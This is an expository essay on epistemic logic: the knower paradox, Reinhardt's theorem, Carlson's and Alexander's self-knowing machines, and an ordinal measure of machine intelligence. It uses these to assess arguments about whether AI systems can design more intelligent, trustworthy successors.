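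Montague's argument assumes, without listing it, that the agent knows it is truthful. The proof of R uses the agent's truthfulness, and the rule then implies that the agent knows R. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) observes that the knower paradox depends on the agent knowing that it is truthful, and that some presentations build this assumption into such a rule instead of stating it. One way to avoid the paradox is therefore to let the agent be truthful without knowing that it is. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* proves that this works even when K is a predicate. Its system contains PA and the predicate forms of E2, E3 and E4, but the agent need not know anything whose proof relied on E3. To show that the system is consistent, the paper interprets "the agent knows φ" as "φ follows from the axioms other than E3".

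### Why the paradox needs a predicate

We cannot construct D in this way in Epistemic Arithmetic, because its K is an operator. The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a variable that stands for a number, such as "x is not in W_e". If K were a predicate, K(x) would be such a formula, where x can be the code of any sentence. But an operator attaches to a sentence, not a number, so "K(x)" is not a formula.

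The axioms for the operator are consistent with known truthfulness. Suppose we read K(φ) as "it is true that φ". Erasing K from a sentence then doesn't change whether the sentence is true. K(φ) → φ and K(K(φ) → φ) both become φ → φ, and E1, E2 and E4 are also true under this reading. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* uses this interpretation in several proofs and remarks that it would be impossible for a predicate, which would have to be the kind of truth predicate that Tarski ruled out. An agent that knew every truth would not be a knowing machine, because no program lists all the truths of arithmetic, so the interpretation shows only that the axioms themselves are consistent.

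A machine that knows its own code e has a predicate for its knowledge as well as the operator K. It knows that K(φ) holds exactly when ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e, for every φ, and the diagonal lemma applies to "in W_e" because it is an ordinary arithmetical predicate. The sentence G above uses this predicate where a knower paradox would use K. Reinhardt's theorem is in effect the knower paradox for an operator, and the machine's knowledge of its own program supplies the self-reference that the operator alone does not.

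### How AI researchers responded

In the 1980s, the choice between operators and predicates was a practical one for researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that designs formal languages for programs to reason in. As Bolander explains in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, predicates were attractive because they let agents express stronger beliefs about themselves and reason more powerfully about reasoning. Perlis gives the example of an agent that believes at least one of its beliefs is false but cannot say which. With a predicate, this is ∃x(Bel(x) ∧ ¬True(x)), where x stands for a sentence. By contrast, no single sentence of Epistemic Arithmetic expresses "everything I know is true".

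Predicates also avoid a problem with substitution. In another of Perlis's examples, John believes that Bill's phone number is 277-1265. Kathy has the same number. With an operator, the usual rule that equal terms can replace each other implies that John believes Bill and Kathy have the same number, though he may not know that they do. With a predicate, John's belief is a quoted sentence, and the rule doesn't apply inside quotation marks.

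AI researchers knew early on that treating knowledge as a predicate causes problems. *axiomatizing knowledge using consistency* (1981), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, lists Kaplan and Montague's assumptions as "three desirable axioms" that are inconsistent together. It also considers an agent that knows everything provable from what it knows. If such an agent's knowledge were inconsistent, it would know everything, so proving that it doesn't know something, such as whether it is raining, would also prove that its knowledge is consistent.

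Perlis wrote that the results of Montague and others had driven research towards operators, which he argued were no safer. He thought everyday reasoning requires a language that can describe the result of changing a sentence, as in "If you had said *John* instead of *Mr. Smith*, I would have understood". He therefore took a standard logic with the operator Know and added both a way to name the result of a substitution and a truth predicate with axioms weak enough to be consistent by themselves. In this larger language he constructed a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", and Montague's contradiction followed. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, likewise argues that turning knowledge into an operator is not enough to avoid the paradox. These arguments fit Reinhardt's theorem, in which the operator leads to no contradiction until the agent knows that some predicate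 of sentences agrees with it.

Others kept the predicate and weakened the axioms. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque restricted the axioms to sentences that correspond to formulas of the operator language. D corresponds to no such formula, so no axiom applies to it.

Perlis's own proposal separates belief from knowledge. An agent believes whatever its theory proves, and it knows whatever it believes that is also true, where "true" again obeys weakened axioms. Knowledge then implies truth, but there are now some sentences the agent can prove without being able to prove that it knows them. For example, it can prove that it knows "the cat is on the mat or the cat is not on the mat", but if BB is a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe BB", it cannot prove that it knows "BB or not BB", which is also a truth of logic. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*,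 also uses a truth predicate to express that knowledge requires truth, and obtains a consistent theory whose axioms cover all sentences of the language, including those about knowledge.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that an agent cannot avoid the difficulty by claiming only to believe things. In Perlis's statement of the result, the agent believes arithmetic, every truth of logic, whatever follows from its beliefs, and every sentence of the form "if I believe φ, then φ". When it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Its beliefs need not be true. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "I believe ¬D". As in the knower paradox, the agent comes to believe ¬D. It then believes that it believes ¬D, and it believes that this is equivalent to D, so it believes D as well. It now believes a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it believes everything.

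### An agent that holds a copy of its own weights

Alexander claims that no suitably idealized AI can know its own code, but the claim needs the addition "and its own truthfulness", which he makes in a footnote. Without that addition, the claim is false in the everyday sense of "know its own code". For example, an agent built on a language model may have access to its weights (the numbers that the model acquired in training) and the software that runs them. It can then read every weight, copy the weights, alter the copy and run it, none of which conflicts with the theorem.

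The agent's code, in the theorem's sense, includes the stored state, the command and any seed as well as the weights. The same weights may produce a different list in a different conversation.

An agent that studies its own stored state changes that state. Perlis imagines an agent with exactly two beliefs, A and B. If the agent comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it then has three, and the new one is false. In the same way, an agent that studies a snapshot of itself ends up with what Perlis calls "a faithful picture of what it was, not what it is".

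A programmer can get around this obstacle by using Kleene's recursion theorem to write a program that computes its own complete code, including the part that does the computing. Alexander uses this to construct a machine that knows its own code but not its own truthfulness. Reinhardt's theorem applies even to an agent whose description of itself is complete and up to date.

Suppose the agent has such a picture, is deterministic and truthful, and knows that it is truthful. From its weights, software, stored state, seed and command, it assembles a program m that lists whatever a copy of the agent would list. Since the copy behaves exactly like the agent, m in fact lists everything the agent knows and nothing else.

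The agent can know a great deal about m. It can learn what its copy will do in the next million steps by running the copy for that long. For any sentence φ that the agent knows, it can run m until φ appears and so learn that m lists φ. If the agent satisfies E4, it also knows that it knows φ, so it knows that K(φ) holds if and only if ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_m. The difficulty comes from sentences that m never lists, because the agent cannot learn by running m that a sentence will never appear.

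The agent can now write a short program d that runs m, watches for sentences of the form "program n never prints n", and prints n whenever one appears. It then asks itself whether program d ever prints d, and reasons as follows:

1. Suppose program d prints d. Then m lists "program d never prints d".
2. If m lists that sentence, I know it.
3. If I know that sentence, it is true.
4. So program d never prints d.

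The first line follows from how the agent wrote d, and the third is an instance of its own truthfulness. The second line identifies the agent with the file, because it treats what m lists as what "I" know. If the agent also knows the second line, it knows the conclusion and will list it. Its copy will list it too, so program d will print d, as anyone who runs d for long enough can see. This makes the conclusion false, so the agent has listed a false sentence of arithmetic, which contradicts the assumption that it is truthful.

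The agent therefore cannot know the second line. This result is stronger than the original theorem, because the second line is only half of the claim that m lists exactly what the agent knows. The other half, that m lists everything the agent knows, must be true for the argument to work, but the agent need not know it.

The same problem arises even if the agent does not recognize m as its own program. Suppose it studies m and comes to know "if m lists 'program d never prints d', that sentence is true". It can then go directly from the first line to the fourth without mentioning itself, and it makes the same mistake. A truthful agent can have the program that generates its knowledge and examine it without limit, but it cannot know that the program lists only truths.

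An agent could easily get good evidence for the second line by comparing checksums, reading the documentation of the system it runs on, or asking the engineers. Most people would say that an agent with this evidence knows which file it is running from. If its list includes this knowledge, then by the theorem the agent must either lack the third line, which is an instance of its own truthfulness, or fail to draw the conclusion. Knowing that it is truthful seems harder for an agent than knowing its program. No test comparable to a checksum shows that an agent will never list a falsehood, and an agent that has made any errors has a reason to doubt its own truthfulness.

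An agent that fails E3 because it sometimes lists falsehoods still faces the difficulty. Its reasoning about program d depends only on its accepting that it is truthful. If it accepts all three premises, it will list "program d never prints d" whether or not its other claims are true. It can then run d, watch it print d, and list that as well. If its list is closed under logic, the list now contains every sentence of the language, much as in Thomason's result about belief.

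## Machines that know either their program or their truthfulness

Reinhardt's theorem rules out a truthful machine that knows both its own truthfulness and its own program, but logicians have constructed truthful machines that know one or the other. In 2000, Timothy Carlson presented a machine that knows that it is truthful and that it is some machine, but not which one. Alexander's machine knows which machine it is, but not that it is truthful.

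Both constructions start with a list of axioms in the language of Epistemic Arithmetic and define a machine that knows exactly what follows from them. K(φ) then means that φ follows from the axioms. The axioms contain K, so the hard part is showing that they are true under this meaning of K. If they are, the machine is truthful, because whatever follows from true axioms is also true.

### Known truthfulness by itself

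*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* gives a short proof that a machine can know its own truthfulness, simplifying arguments by Shapiro and Carlson. Let Σ contain the axioms of PA, K(φ) → φ for every φ, and the statements that the agent knows logic and arithmetic and draws conclusions from them. The obvious way to check that Σ is true is circular. K(φ) → φ means that φ is true if it follows from Σ, and we can be sure of this for every φ only if we already know that Σ is true. Even K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is true only if Σ is consistent.

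The proof avoids the circle by temporarily giving K a stricter meaning. K(φ) counts as true when φ follows from Σ and φ is also true. This is a proper definition because φ contains fewer Ks than K(φ), so we can settle the sentences without K first and work upwards. K(φ) → φ is now true by definition, and the other axioms are easy to check. For example, if φ → ψ and φ both follow from Σ and are both true, the same holds for ψ. So all of Σ is true under the stricter meaning, and so is everything that follows from it. The extra condition therefore excludes nothing, and the two meanings of K agree. The machine that knows exactly the consequences of Σ is truthful, and it knows K(φ) → φ because this is one of its axioms.

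### Carlson's theorem

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine of this kind could also know that it is a machine. In symbols, for every formula φ(x):

K(∃e∀x(K(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_e))

Here K comes before ∃e, so the machine only has to list the sentence that begins "there is a program e such that". The formula that Reinhardt refuted requires the machine to list a version of that sentence with a particular number in place of e.

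Without the outer K, the formula is true of every machine. Given a program that lists what the machine knows, we can write another that prints x whenever φ(x) appears on the list. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that this claim stays true whatever else the machine knows, provided a program can still list its knowledge. Combining the claim with known truthfulness is difficult. The stricter meaning of K no longer helps, because we would need a program that prints x exactly when φ(x) follows from the axioms and is true. We can be sure such a program exists only after showing that the axioms are true, so the argument is circular again.

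Carlson avoided the circularity by building up the machine's knowledge in stages. Alexander's version of the method replaces the single operator K with a series of operators K⁰, K¹, K² and so on. K⁵(φ) means that φ follows from the axioms that mention only stages before 5. If we have already shown those axioms to be true, then the axiom K⁵(φ) → φ is true as well, so we can start at stage 0 and work upwards.

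The whole numbers do not provide enough stages, so Carlson used the *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later by ω·2, ω·ω and much larger ordinals. A proof by stages still works because counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps.

Finally, we erase the superscripts, so that K⁵ and K^ω both become K, and obtain the axioms we wanted. Erasing them could turn a true sentence into a false one, since more sentences may follow at later stages than at earlier ones. But some stages come so late that later ones add nothing about the stages before them. Let α be such a stage. Suppose a sentence about stages before α has a proof that also uses axioms about α or later stages. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many stages. The axioms have the same form at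 every stage, so we can replace the late stages with unused ones below α, keeping them in the same order. This replacement, which Alexander calls collapsing the proof, gives a proof of the same sentence that uses only stages before α.

The replacement must preserve more than the order, because some of the axioms state that certain stages agree with each other. To find stages that allow this, Carlson needed his own earlier theorems about the structure of the ordinals. Suitable stages are ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on, where ε₀ is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and the rest of that sequence. If the superscripts in a sentence all come from this list, erasing them does not affect its truth. (A weaker version of the theorem has an elementary proof that uses a smaller ordinal.)

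The ordinals appear only in the proof. The machine is a program that lists whatever follows from Epistemic Arithmetic together with the claim that it is a machine.

### What Carlson's machine knows about its own ignorance

Let φ(x) again be "program x never prints its own code", or x ∉ W_x. Carlson's machine knows that some program e prints exactly the numbers x for which it knows "x ∉ W_x". It can then reason about this e without knowing which number it is:

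1. Suppose e prints its own code. Then I know "e ∉ W_e".
2. Whatever I know is true, so e does not print its own code. This contradicts the supposition.
3. So e does not print its own code, and "e ∉ W_e" is true.
4. But e prints every number x for which I know "x ∉ W_x". Since e does not print e, I do not know "e ∉ W_e".

The machine therefore knows ∃x(x ∉ W_x ∧ ¬K(x ∉ W_x)), that is, that there is some truth of the form "x ∉ W_x" that it does not know. *A note on knowing machines* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) presents a result of this form as a corollary about Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

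The machine cannot name an example. Suppose it knew "5014 ∉ W_5014, and I do not know that 5014 ∉ W_5014". By closure, it would know the first half, but the second half would also have to be true, so it would not know the first half. For the same reason, nobody can know "it is raining and I do not know that it is raining", although the sentence may well be true.

Carlson's machine cannot know its own program, even though that program only has to derive consequences from a short list of axioms. Its ignorance is therefore not due to complexity, unlike in the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's 1967 suggestion that he might be a Turing machine with "such a complex machine table (program) that I cannot ascertain what it is" (quoted by Aldini and colleagues). The machine can write down the sentence "e ∉ W_e" with the right number in it, but adding the sentence to its axioms would not complete its knowledge,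 because that would produce a different machine. If the new machine was still truthful and still knew that it was truthful and a machine, the same argument would apply to it with another e.

### A machine that knows its exact program

Alexander constructs a machine that knows its own code by writing down a separate set of axioms Σ(n) for each number n. Slightly simplified, Σ(n) contains:

- E1, E2 and E4;
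- the axioms of PA, with induction extended to formulas that contain K;
- K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_n, for every sentence φ;
- K(σ) for every sentence σ in Σ(n), including the sentences that this rule itself adds.

The third item means "my knowledge is what program n lists". In the full version, program n lists pairs of a number and a formula, so the claim also covers formulas with a variable. Σ(n) does not include E3, the axiom of truthfulness.

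For most n, the claim about program n is false. For example, if program n prints nothing, the third item implies that the agent knows nothing, although by E1 it knows every truth of logic. We need a number n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n). For any n, we can write a program that lists these consequences, and we can compute its code f(n) from n. So we need an n for which programs n and f(n) list the same sentences.

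Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is one. By the theorem, for every computable way f of turning one program's code into another's, there is a program n that prints the same numbers as program f(n). To prove it, we write a program in two parts. Part A is a single instruction to store a certain text, and the text is a complete copy of part B. When part B runs, it does the following:

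1. It takes the stored text and puts the storing instruction in front of it, which reproduces part A.
2. It adds the stored text once more, which reproduces part B. It now has the text of the whole program and can calculate its code, n.
3. It calculates f(n) and runs program f(n), printing whatever that program prints.

For this n, let the machine know exactly the consequences of Σ(n). The table shows why each axiom in Σ(n) is true of this machine.

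| Axiom | Why it is true |
|---|---|
| E1 | A logically valid sentence follows from any axioms at all. |
| E2 | If φ → ψ and φ both follow from Σ(n), so does ψ. |
| E4 | If φ follows from Σ(n), it follows from finitely many axioms. Σ(n) also states that the agent knows each of these axioms, and that it knows the logical step from them to φ. So K(φ) follows too. |
| PA | The axioms are about the ordinary whole numbers, and induction holds there for every property, including those that involve K. |
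| K(φ) ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_n | The machine knows φ when φ follows from Σ(n), which is when program f(n) lists it, which is when program n lists it. |
| K(σ), for σ in Σ(n) | Every axiom follows from the axioms. |

So everything in Σ(n) is true, and so is everything that follows from it. The machine is therefore truthful, which means E3 holds of it. The proof is much shorter than Carlson's because we did not have to assume E3 in the check. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* explains that Carlson's task was hard because his machine had to know its own truthfulness.

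### Where Reinhardt's argument stops

In the proof of Reinhardt's theorem, N is the sentence "e ∉ W_e". Alexander's machine knows K(N) ↔ e ∈ W_e, which amounts to K(N) ↔ ¬N. It does not know that it is truthful about N (K(N) → N), so it never derives N and no contradiction arises.

We know that N is true because we know that the machine is truthful. The machine can conclude only that if it is right about N, then N is true. Since it knows K(N) ↔ ¬N, being right about N is equivalent to N, so it cannot learn one without learning the other.

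N is not the only fact about its own truthfulness that the machine fails to know. For this machine, knowing a sentence is the same as being able to derive it from Σ(n), and K obeys the rules that the proof of Löb's theorem needs. So, by Löb's theorem, the machine knows K(φ) → φ only when it knows φ. It does not know ¬K(0 = 1), because if it did, it would also know K(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and would therefore know 0 = 1.

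The machine never lists any sentence of the form ¬K(φ). An agent that knew a contradiction would know everything, so ¬K(φ) implies that the agent does not know a contradiction, and this machine cannot establish that about itself.

| Sentence | Carlson's machine | Alexander's machine |
|---|---|---|
| "If I know φ, then φ" | Knows it for every φ | Knows it only when it already knows φ |
| "I know exactly the sentences that program n lists", with the correct n, as one claim for each sentence | Does not know every such claim | Knows every such claim |
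| "I do not know that 0 = 1" | Knows it | Does not know it |
| "Some truth of the form x ∉ W_x is unknown to me" | Knows it | Does not know it |

One might object that an agent that understands the word "know" must know that knowledge implies truth. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* replies with a distinction Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. Mathematicians might be convinced that their mathematics is sound by an argument from outside mathematics, such as one based on its long record of success. They could accept that whatever they know is true while doubting that this can be proved mathematically. Alexander's construction suggests another reply. His machine knows that K(φ) holds exactly when program n lists φ. For this machine, "if I know φ, then φ" is equivalent to "if program n lists φ, then φ", which is a claim about a particular program and does not follow from the meaning of "know".

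### A special case of known truthfulness

Aldini and colleagues looked for a middle case in their 2015 talk and in a longer paper, *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*. They start with a machine that knows its own code and use an interpreter, a program that can run any other program. Here f_x(y) is the output of program x on input y, and φ(x) is the statement "f_x(x) = 1", meaning that program x outputs 1 when it runs on its own code. The machine knows that a particular program e lists exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). If W_e is the set that e lists, substituting e for x shows that the machine knows K(φ(e)) ↔ e ∈ W_e.

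If program e outputs 1 exactly for the numbers on its list, then "e ∈ W_e" and φ(e) are the same claim. The machine therefore knows K(φ(e)) ↔ φ(e), which includes one instance of its own truthfulness, K(φ(e)) → φ(e). Aldini and colleagues conclude that a machine which knows which universal machine it is also knows that its knowledge is truthful. They add that this holds only for the special case and the machine loses this awareness for other inputs. In the version published as *Theory of Knowing Machines* (2016), they claim the result "for (at least) a specific case".

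The result is compatible with Reinhardt's theorem, whose proof uses the opposite sentence, "e ∉ W_e". However, it gives Alexander's machine no confidence that the machine didn't already have. By Löb's theorem, if the machine knows K(φ(e)) → φ(e), it also knows φ(e), and K(φ(e)) → φ(e) follows from φ(e) alone. The sentence φ(e) is equivalent to the claim that the machine knows it, the kind of sentence Henkin asked about in 1952. The same reasoning rules out other middle cases for this machine. It cannot even know in general that "program x stops" is true whenever it knows that sentence, because it would then have to know a falsehood about any program that never stops.

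### What the choice would mean for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent's list satisfies the axioms of one machine or the other, and its engineers ask it about itself. An agent like Alexander's machine could identify the program that generates its list, but if the engineers asked whether it would ever list 0 = 1, it would never list the correct answer, "no". An agent like Carlson's machine would answer "no". But if the engineers showed it a program that derives the consequences of its axioms and asked whether that program would ever list 0 = 1, it could not prove the answer, by Gödel's second theorem.

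The engineers should not judge either agent's reliability by its answer. An inconsistent machine also endorses itself, so self-endorsement is no reason to trust an agent. The agent like Alexander's is perfectly truthful, so its failure to endorse itself is no reason to distrust it. The choice between them matters more for how the agent itself reasons, because an agent like Alexander's cannot use its own truthfulness as a premise.

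Neither agent has to be uncertain in the ordinary sense. K covers only what the agent would list as known, so the theorems still allow an agent to believe, from its past record, that it is very probably right. It could also have excellent evidence about which file it is running from. The agent must give up one of the two only as *knowledge* in the sense of K, which is closed under logical consequence.

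The construction gives little support for the suggestion in *The Rule of Global Necessitation* that a truthful machine which knows its own code "could be useful in the real world". *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* identifies a machine with the set of sentences it knows and states that it is not about artificial intelligence. Under this definition, a machine that lists nothing is truthful. Carlson's and Alexander's machines know a good deal of arithmetic, but they only list theorems. Neither proof concerns answering a question in time to be useful or acting on the answer.

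Alexander's machine knows its own code only because Alexander chose n so that the claim about program n would be true, and then made that claim an axiom. An AI agent would have to learn its code by examining itself. We know the machine is truthful because we can check a short list of axioms, but an agent trained on data may not have such a list.

Learning a new truth can also make Alexander's truthful machine untruthful. Suppose it accepts a truth σ that does not follow from Σ(n). It now knows σ, so it concludes from its old axiom about program n that program n lists σ, which is false. To prevent this, the machine would have to replace its description of itself whenever it learned something it could not already derive. Carlson's machine claims only that *some* program lists its knowledge, which remains true when it learns σ.

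## A machine that knows the program and truthfulness of another

Reinhardt's theorem allows a machine to know both the program and the truthfulness of a different machine. Alexander calls such knowledge total endorsement. He proves that if machine A totally endorses machine B, then A ranks above B on a scale of mathematical knowledge. He uses this result to argue that machines may be unable to design ever more intelligent machines.

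With two machines we need two operators. K_A(φ) means that A knows φ, and K_B(φ) means that B knows φ. Both machines satisfy E1 to E3, so both are truthful. A totally endorses B when two conditions hold:

- A knows that B is truthful. In symbols, K_A(K_B(φ) → φ) for every φ. If φ contains a variable x, A knows the general statement "for every x, if B knows φ(x), then φ(x)".
- A knows B's program. For every formula φ(x), there is a number n such that K_A(∀x(K_B(φ(x)) ↔ x ∈ W_n)).

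The inner operator in the second condition is B's, because A has to know which program lists B's knowledge. In these terms, Reinhardt's theorem is that no machine totally endorses itself.

### Why the endorser knows more

If A knows arithmetic, it knows everything that B knows. Suppose B knows φ. A can run B's program until φ appears, so A knows that B knows φ. A also knows that B is truthful, so it knows φ.

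A also knows something that B does not. Let program n list everything B knows, and construct G for program n as before, so that G is true exactly when program n never lists it. Since B is truthful, program n never lists G, so G is true. A can follow this reasoning and so knows G, but B does not. In Reinhardt's proof the same reasoning leads to a contradiction because the machine applies it to its own list, whereas here A applies it to B's list.

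In a chain of machines where each totally endorses the next, knowledge therefore shrinks at every step, but that alone does not mean the chain must end. If we remove 0, then 1, then 2 from the set of whole numbers, and so on, the set shrinks at every step but numbers always remain. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander proves, without constructing one, that infinite chains of truthful machines exist if the machines' language has only arithmetic and the knowledge operators. To rule out infinite chains, he extends the language so that it can also express statements about ordinals.

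### Programs that print programs

Alexander uses computer programs as names for ordinals. As in Carlson's proof, the relevant property of the ordinals is that every countdown through them ends. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) arrives at these programs by asking what it takes for an AI to write AIs. A program that prints programs may be unable to print any that print programs themselves, and requiring it to print programs that print programs only moves the problem one level down. So he looks for a kind of program that prints only programs of the same kind.

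He defines the *ordinal notations* as the smallest set of programs that contains every program whose outputs are all in the set. Each notation stands for the least ordinal greater than all the ordinals its outputs stand for.

| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | The program for 1 | 2 |
| Take the text "End", print it, put Print('…') around it, and repeat forever | Programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on | ω |
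| Print the program for ω and stop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| Take the text of the program for ω, print it, put Print('…') around it, and repeat forever | Programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω·2 |

"End" prints nothing, so it prints nothing from outside the collection and therefore belongs to it. Because the collection is the smallest one that fits the definition, it leaves out programs that the definition doesn't require, such as one that prints only itself.

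Someone can write programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, but to reach ω·2 they have to notice the pattern and write a program that continues it. The programs for ω, ω·2 and ω·3 then form a new pattern, which leads to ω·ω. Alexander conjectures that each leap of this kind takes more intelligence than the ones before it.

No program prints all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then be greater than itself.

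### The measure

Alexander defines the intelligence ‖A‖ of a machine A as the least ordinal greater than every ordinal for which A knows a notation. If A knows notations only for 0, 1 and 2, ‖A‖ is 3. If A knows a notation for every whole number but none for ω or any larger ordinal, ‖A‖ is ω.

To know a notation, the machine must know that the program is a notation, not just have the program's text. For example, a program might print "End" and then search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, printing itself if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program is a notation for 1, but a machine that does not know that the conjecture is true may not know this.

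Alexander compares the ordinals to a ladder. For the ladder to be useful for comparing machines, each machine should have a rung it cannot reach, and each truthful machine does. For any such machine, some program lists exactly the notations the machine knows. That program prints only notations, so it is a notation too, and its ordinal equals the machine's measure. The machine cannot know that this program is a notation, because the machine's measure would then be greater than itself.

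Alexander also gives a reason for measuring intelligence with ordinals rather than ordinary numbers. If each machine in an endless series scored at least one point more than the last, the series would eventually overtake every machine with a numerical score. He sees no reason why intelligence should work this way. On his scale, a machine of measure ω could go on forever designing machines of measure 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more intelligent than the last but still less intelligent than their designer.

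The scale is coarse, and a machine can rank above another without knowing everything the other knows. Logicians similarly measure the strength of axiom systems with ordinals. PA has the ordinal ε₀, and adding Con(PA) as an axiom gives a system that proves more but has the same ordinal.

### The theorem and an example

O(x) means that program x is an ordinal notation. Alexander assumes that A knows one rule about ordinals: if everything program y prints is an ordinal notation, then so is y. Suppose A totally endorses B.

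1. A knows B's program, so for some number n, A knows that program n prints exactly those x for which B knows O(x).
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that O(x) is true whenever B knows it.
3. Therefore A knows that everything program n prints is a notation.
4. By the rule about ordinals, A knows that program n is a notation.
5. What A knows in line 1 is true, so program n does print exactly the notations that B knows. Its ordinal is the least one greater than all of theirs, which is ‖B‖.
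6. A therefore knows a notation for ‖B‖, so ‖A‖ is greater than ‖B‖.

For example, suppose B knows that the programs End, Print('End'), Print('Print('End')') and so on are notations, and knows no others. Then ‖B‖ is ω. A copies B's code into a new program n, which runs B and prints x whenever B outputs a sentence of the form "program x is a notation". Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that program n prints only notations. By the rule, program n is a notation too. It stands for ω, so ‖A‖ is at least ω + 1.

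B knows of each program in the series that it is a notation. But no finite number of these facts implies that all the programs are notations, so B can know each fact without knowing the general statement. A infers the general statement from B's truthfulness.

The proof does not use A's knowledge of its own truthfulness, so it also covers a machine that lacks this knowledge. The proof also does not need addition, multiplication or a self-referential sentence like G. A only has to write program n and reason about it, not run it. Alexander makes this point in reply to the objection that simulating B may take far more computation than A can do.

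### No infinite chain of endorsement

Suppose that A₁ totally endorses A₂, A₂ totally endorses A₃, and so on forever. Then ‖A₁‖ > ‖A₂‖ > ‖A₃‖ and so on, which would be an infinite descending sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so the chain of machines is impossible. This corollary does not mention intelligence, so it holds even if one rejects ‖A‖ as a measure of intelligence. It also rules out circles, such as two machines that totally endorse each other.

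Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, proved a counterpart for axiom systems. It concerns sentences of the form "every set of numbers has a certain arithmetical property", and "program x is a notation" is equivalent to a sentence of this form. They considered sufficiently strong systems that prove only true sentences of this form, and showed that there is no infinite sequence of them in which each system proves that the next proves only true sentences of this form. Each system therefore has a rank, and for stronger systems the rank equals the ordinal that logicians already used to measure strength. So Alexander's measure seems natural for this kind of trust, whether or not it measures intelligence.

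*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that a program can generate an infinite sequence of systems in which each proves that the next is right whenever that next system proves that some number passes a mechanical test. No program can list such a sequence for the next more complex kind of arithmetical sentence. If machines design one another by following their programs, with no outside input, a single program can list all of them. This suggests that the machines could not totally endorse one another forever even if they knew only arithmetic, despite the infinite chains that Alexander proved to exist.

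### The argument against an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so cause an intelligence explosion. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the mechanism as recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its ability to improve as well as its performance at particular tasks.

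Alexander argues that his theorem is a reason for scepticism. Suppose that machine S designs machine T:

1. S designed T, so S presumably knows T's program.
2. S wants T to be highly intelligent, so S should design T not to believe mathematical falsehoods. S then presumably knows that T is truthful about mathematics.
3. So S totally endorses T, and by the theorem S ranks above T.

If this is right, no machine can design even one machine more intelligent than itself. People who reject the measure still have to accept the corollary that the process cannot continue forever. Alexander cautiously concludes that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, even if AI becomes very advanced.

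He allows that T may be faster than S and better at solving problems. In the 2020 paper he compares a line of such machines to the hydra game, in which a hydra seems to grow as the player cuts off its heads but always dies if the player keeps cutting. The machines might likewise seem to improve for many generations while their mathematical knowledge shrank.

Alexander extends the theorem to a machine that rewrites itself, with the old version as S and the new one as T. He also covers a designer S that chooses T at random from a list of possible machines. If S knows that T will be truthful whichever machine is chosen, S must know that every machine on the list is truthful, and all of them rank below S.

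### Designing a successor without endorsing it

The second step of the argument is that whoever designs T to be truthful knows that T is truthful. But people who design a bridge to carry a certain load may not know that it will.

A machine that has its own program can print a copy of itself with the same measure. By the theorem, the machine does not totally endorse this copy. Alexander explains that if the machine knew its copy to be truthful, it would also know itself to be truthful, which would contradict Reinhardt's theorem.

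A truthful machine can also build a successor that ranks above it. If B, the machine with measure ω in the example, has its own program, it can write the same program n that A wrote, although B does not know that program n is a notation. B can then build a machine C that knows everything B knows, plus the axiom "program n is a notation" and whatever follows from it. Since B is truthful, the axiom is true, so C is truthful too. C knows a notation for ω, so ‖C‖ is at least ω + 1. C can build its own successor in the same way, and so on without end. Turing studied a similar procedure for formal systems in 1939.

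Every machine in this series is truthful, ranks above its designer, and comes from a single designer that has its complete program. The series therefore rises endlessly on Alexander's scale. This is compatible with his theorem because no designer in the series knows that its successor is truthful. The theorem limits only what a machine can both build and know to be truthful.

As *From Idea to Reality* recounts, John von Neumann had already shown how self-reproducing machines could produce offspring that perform more complex tasks than their parents. His machines only had to construct the offspring, and did not need to know whether what the offspring asserted was true.

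### What designers know about trained systems

Developers of a language model choose the training data, the structure of the network and the training procedure, and training then produces the weights. A designer that keeps a full record of all this, including the random seed, can have the successor's complete program, so Alexander's first step may be correct for some trained systems.

The second step fails because the designer cannot learn from reading the weights that the system will never list a falsehood, and tests cover only finitely many questions. Current language models assert falsehoods, and a truthful designer cannot know something false, so it cannot know that these models are truthful. The theorem requires the designer to know only that the system is truthful about ordinal notations, but designers do not know that either. Training also usually starts from random weights. If the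 designer does not know the seed, by Alexander's argument about random choice it would have to know that every network the training might produce is truthful.

AI companies now use language models to write software, including software that helps to train stronger models. The older model does not know that its successor will be truthful. It usually does not know the successor's program either, because engineers and other models also work on it and the weights do not exist until training ends. Stronger successors built this way are evidence against the assumption that designing a machine means totally endorsing it. The theorem is unaffected, because it applies only to designers that do endorse what they build.

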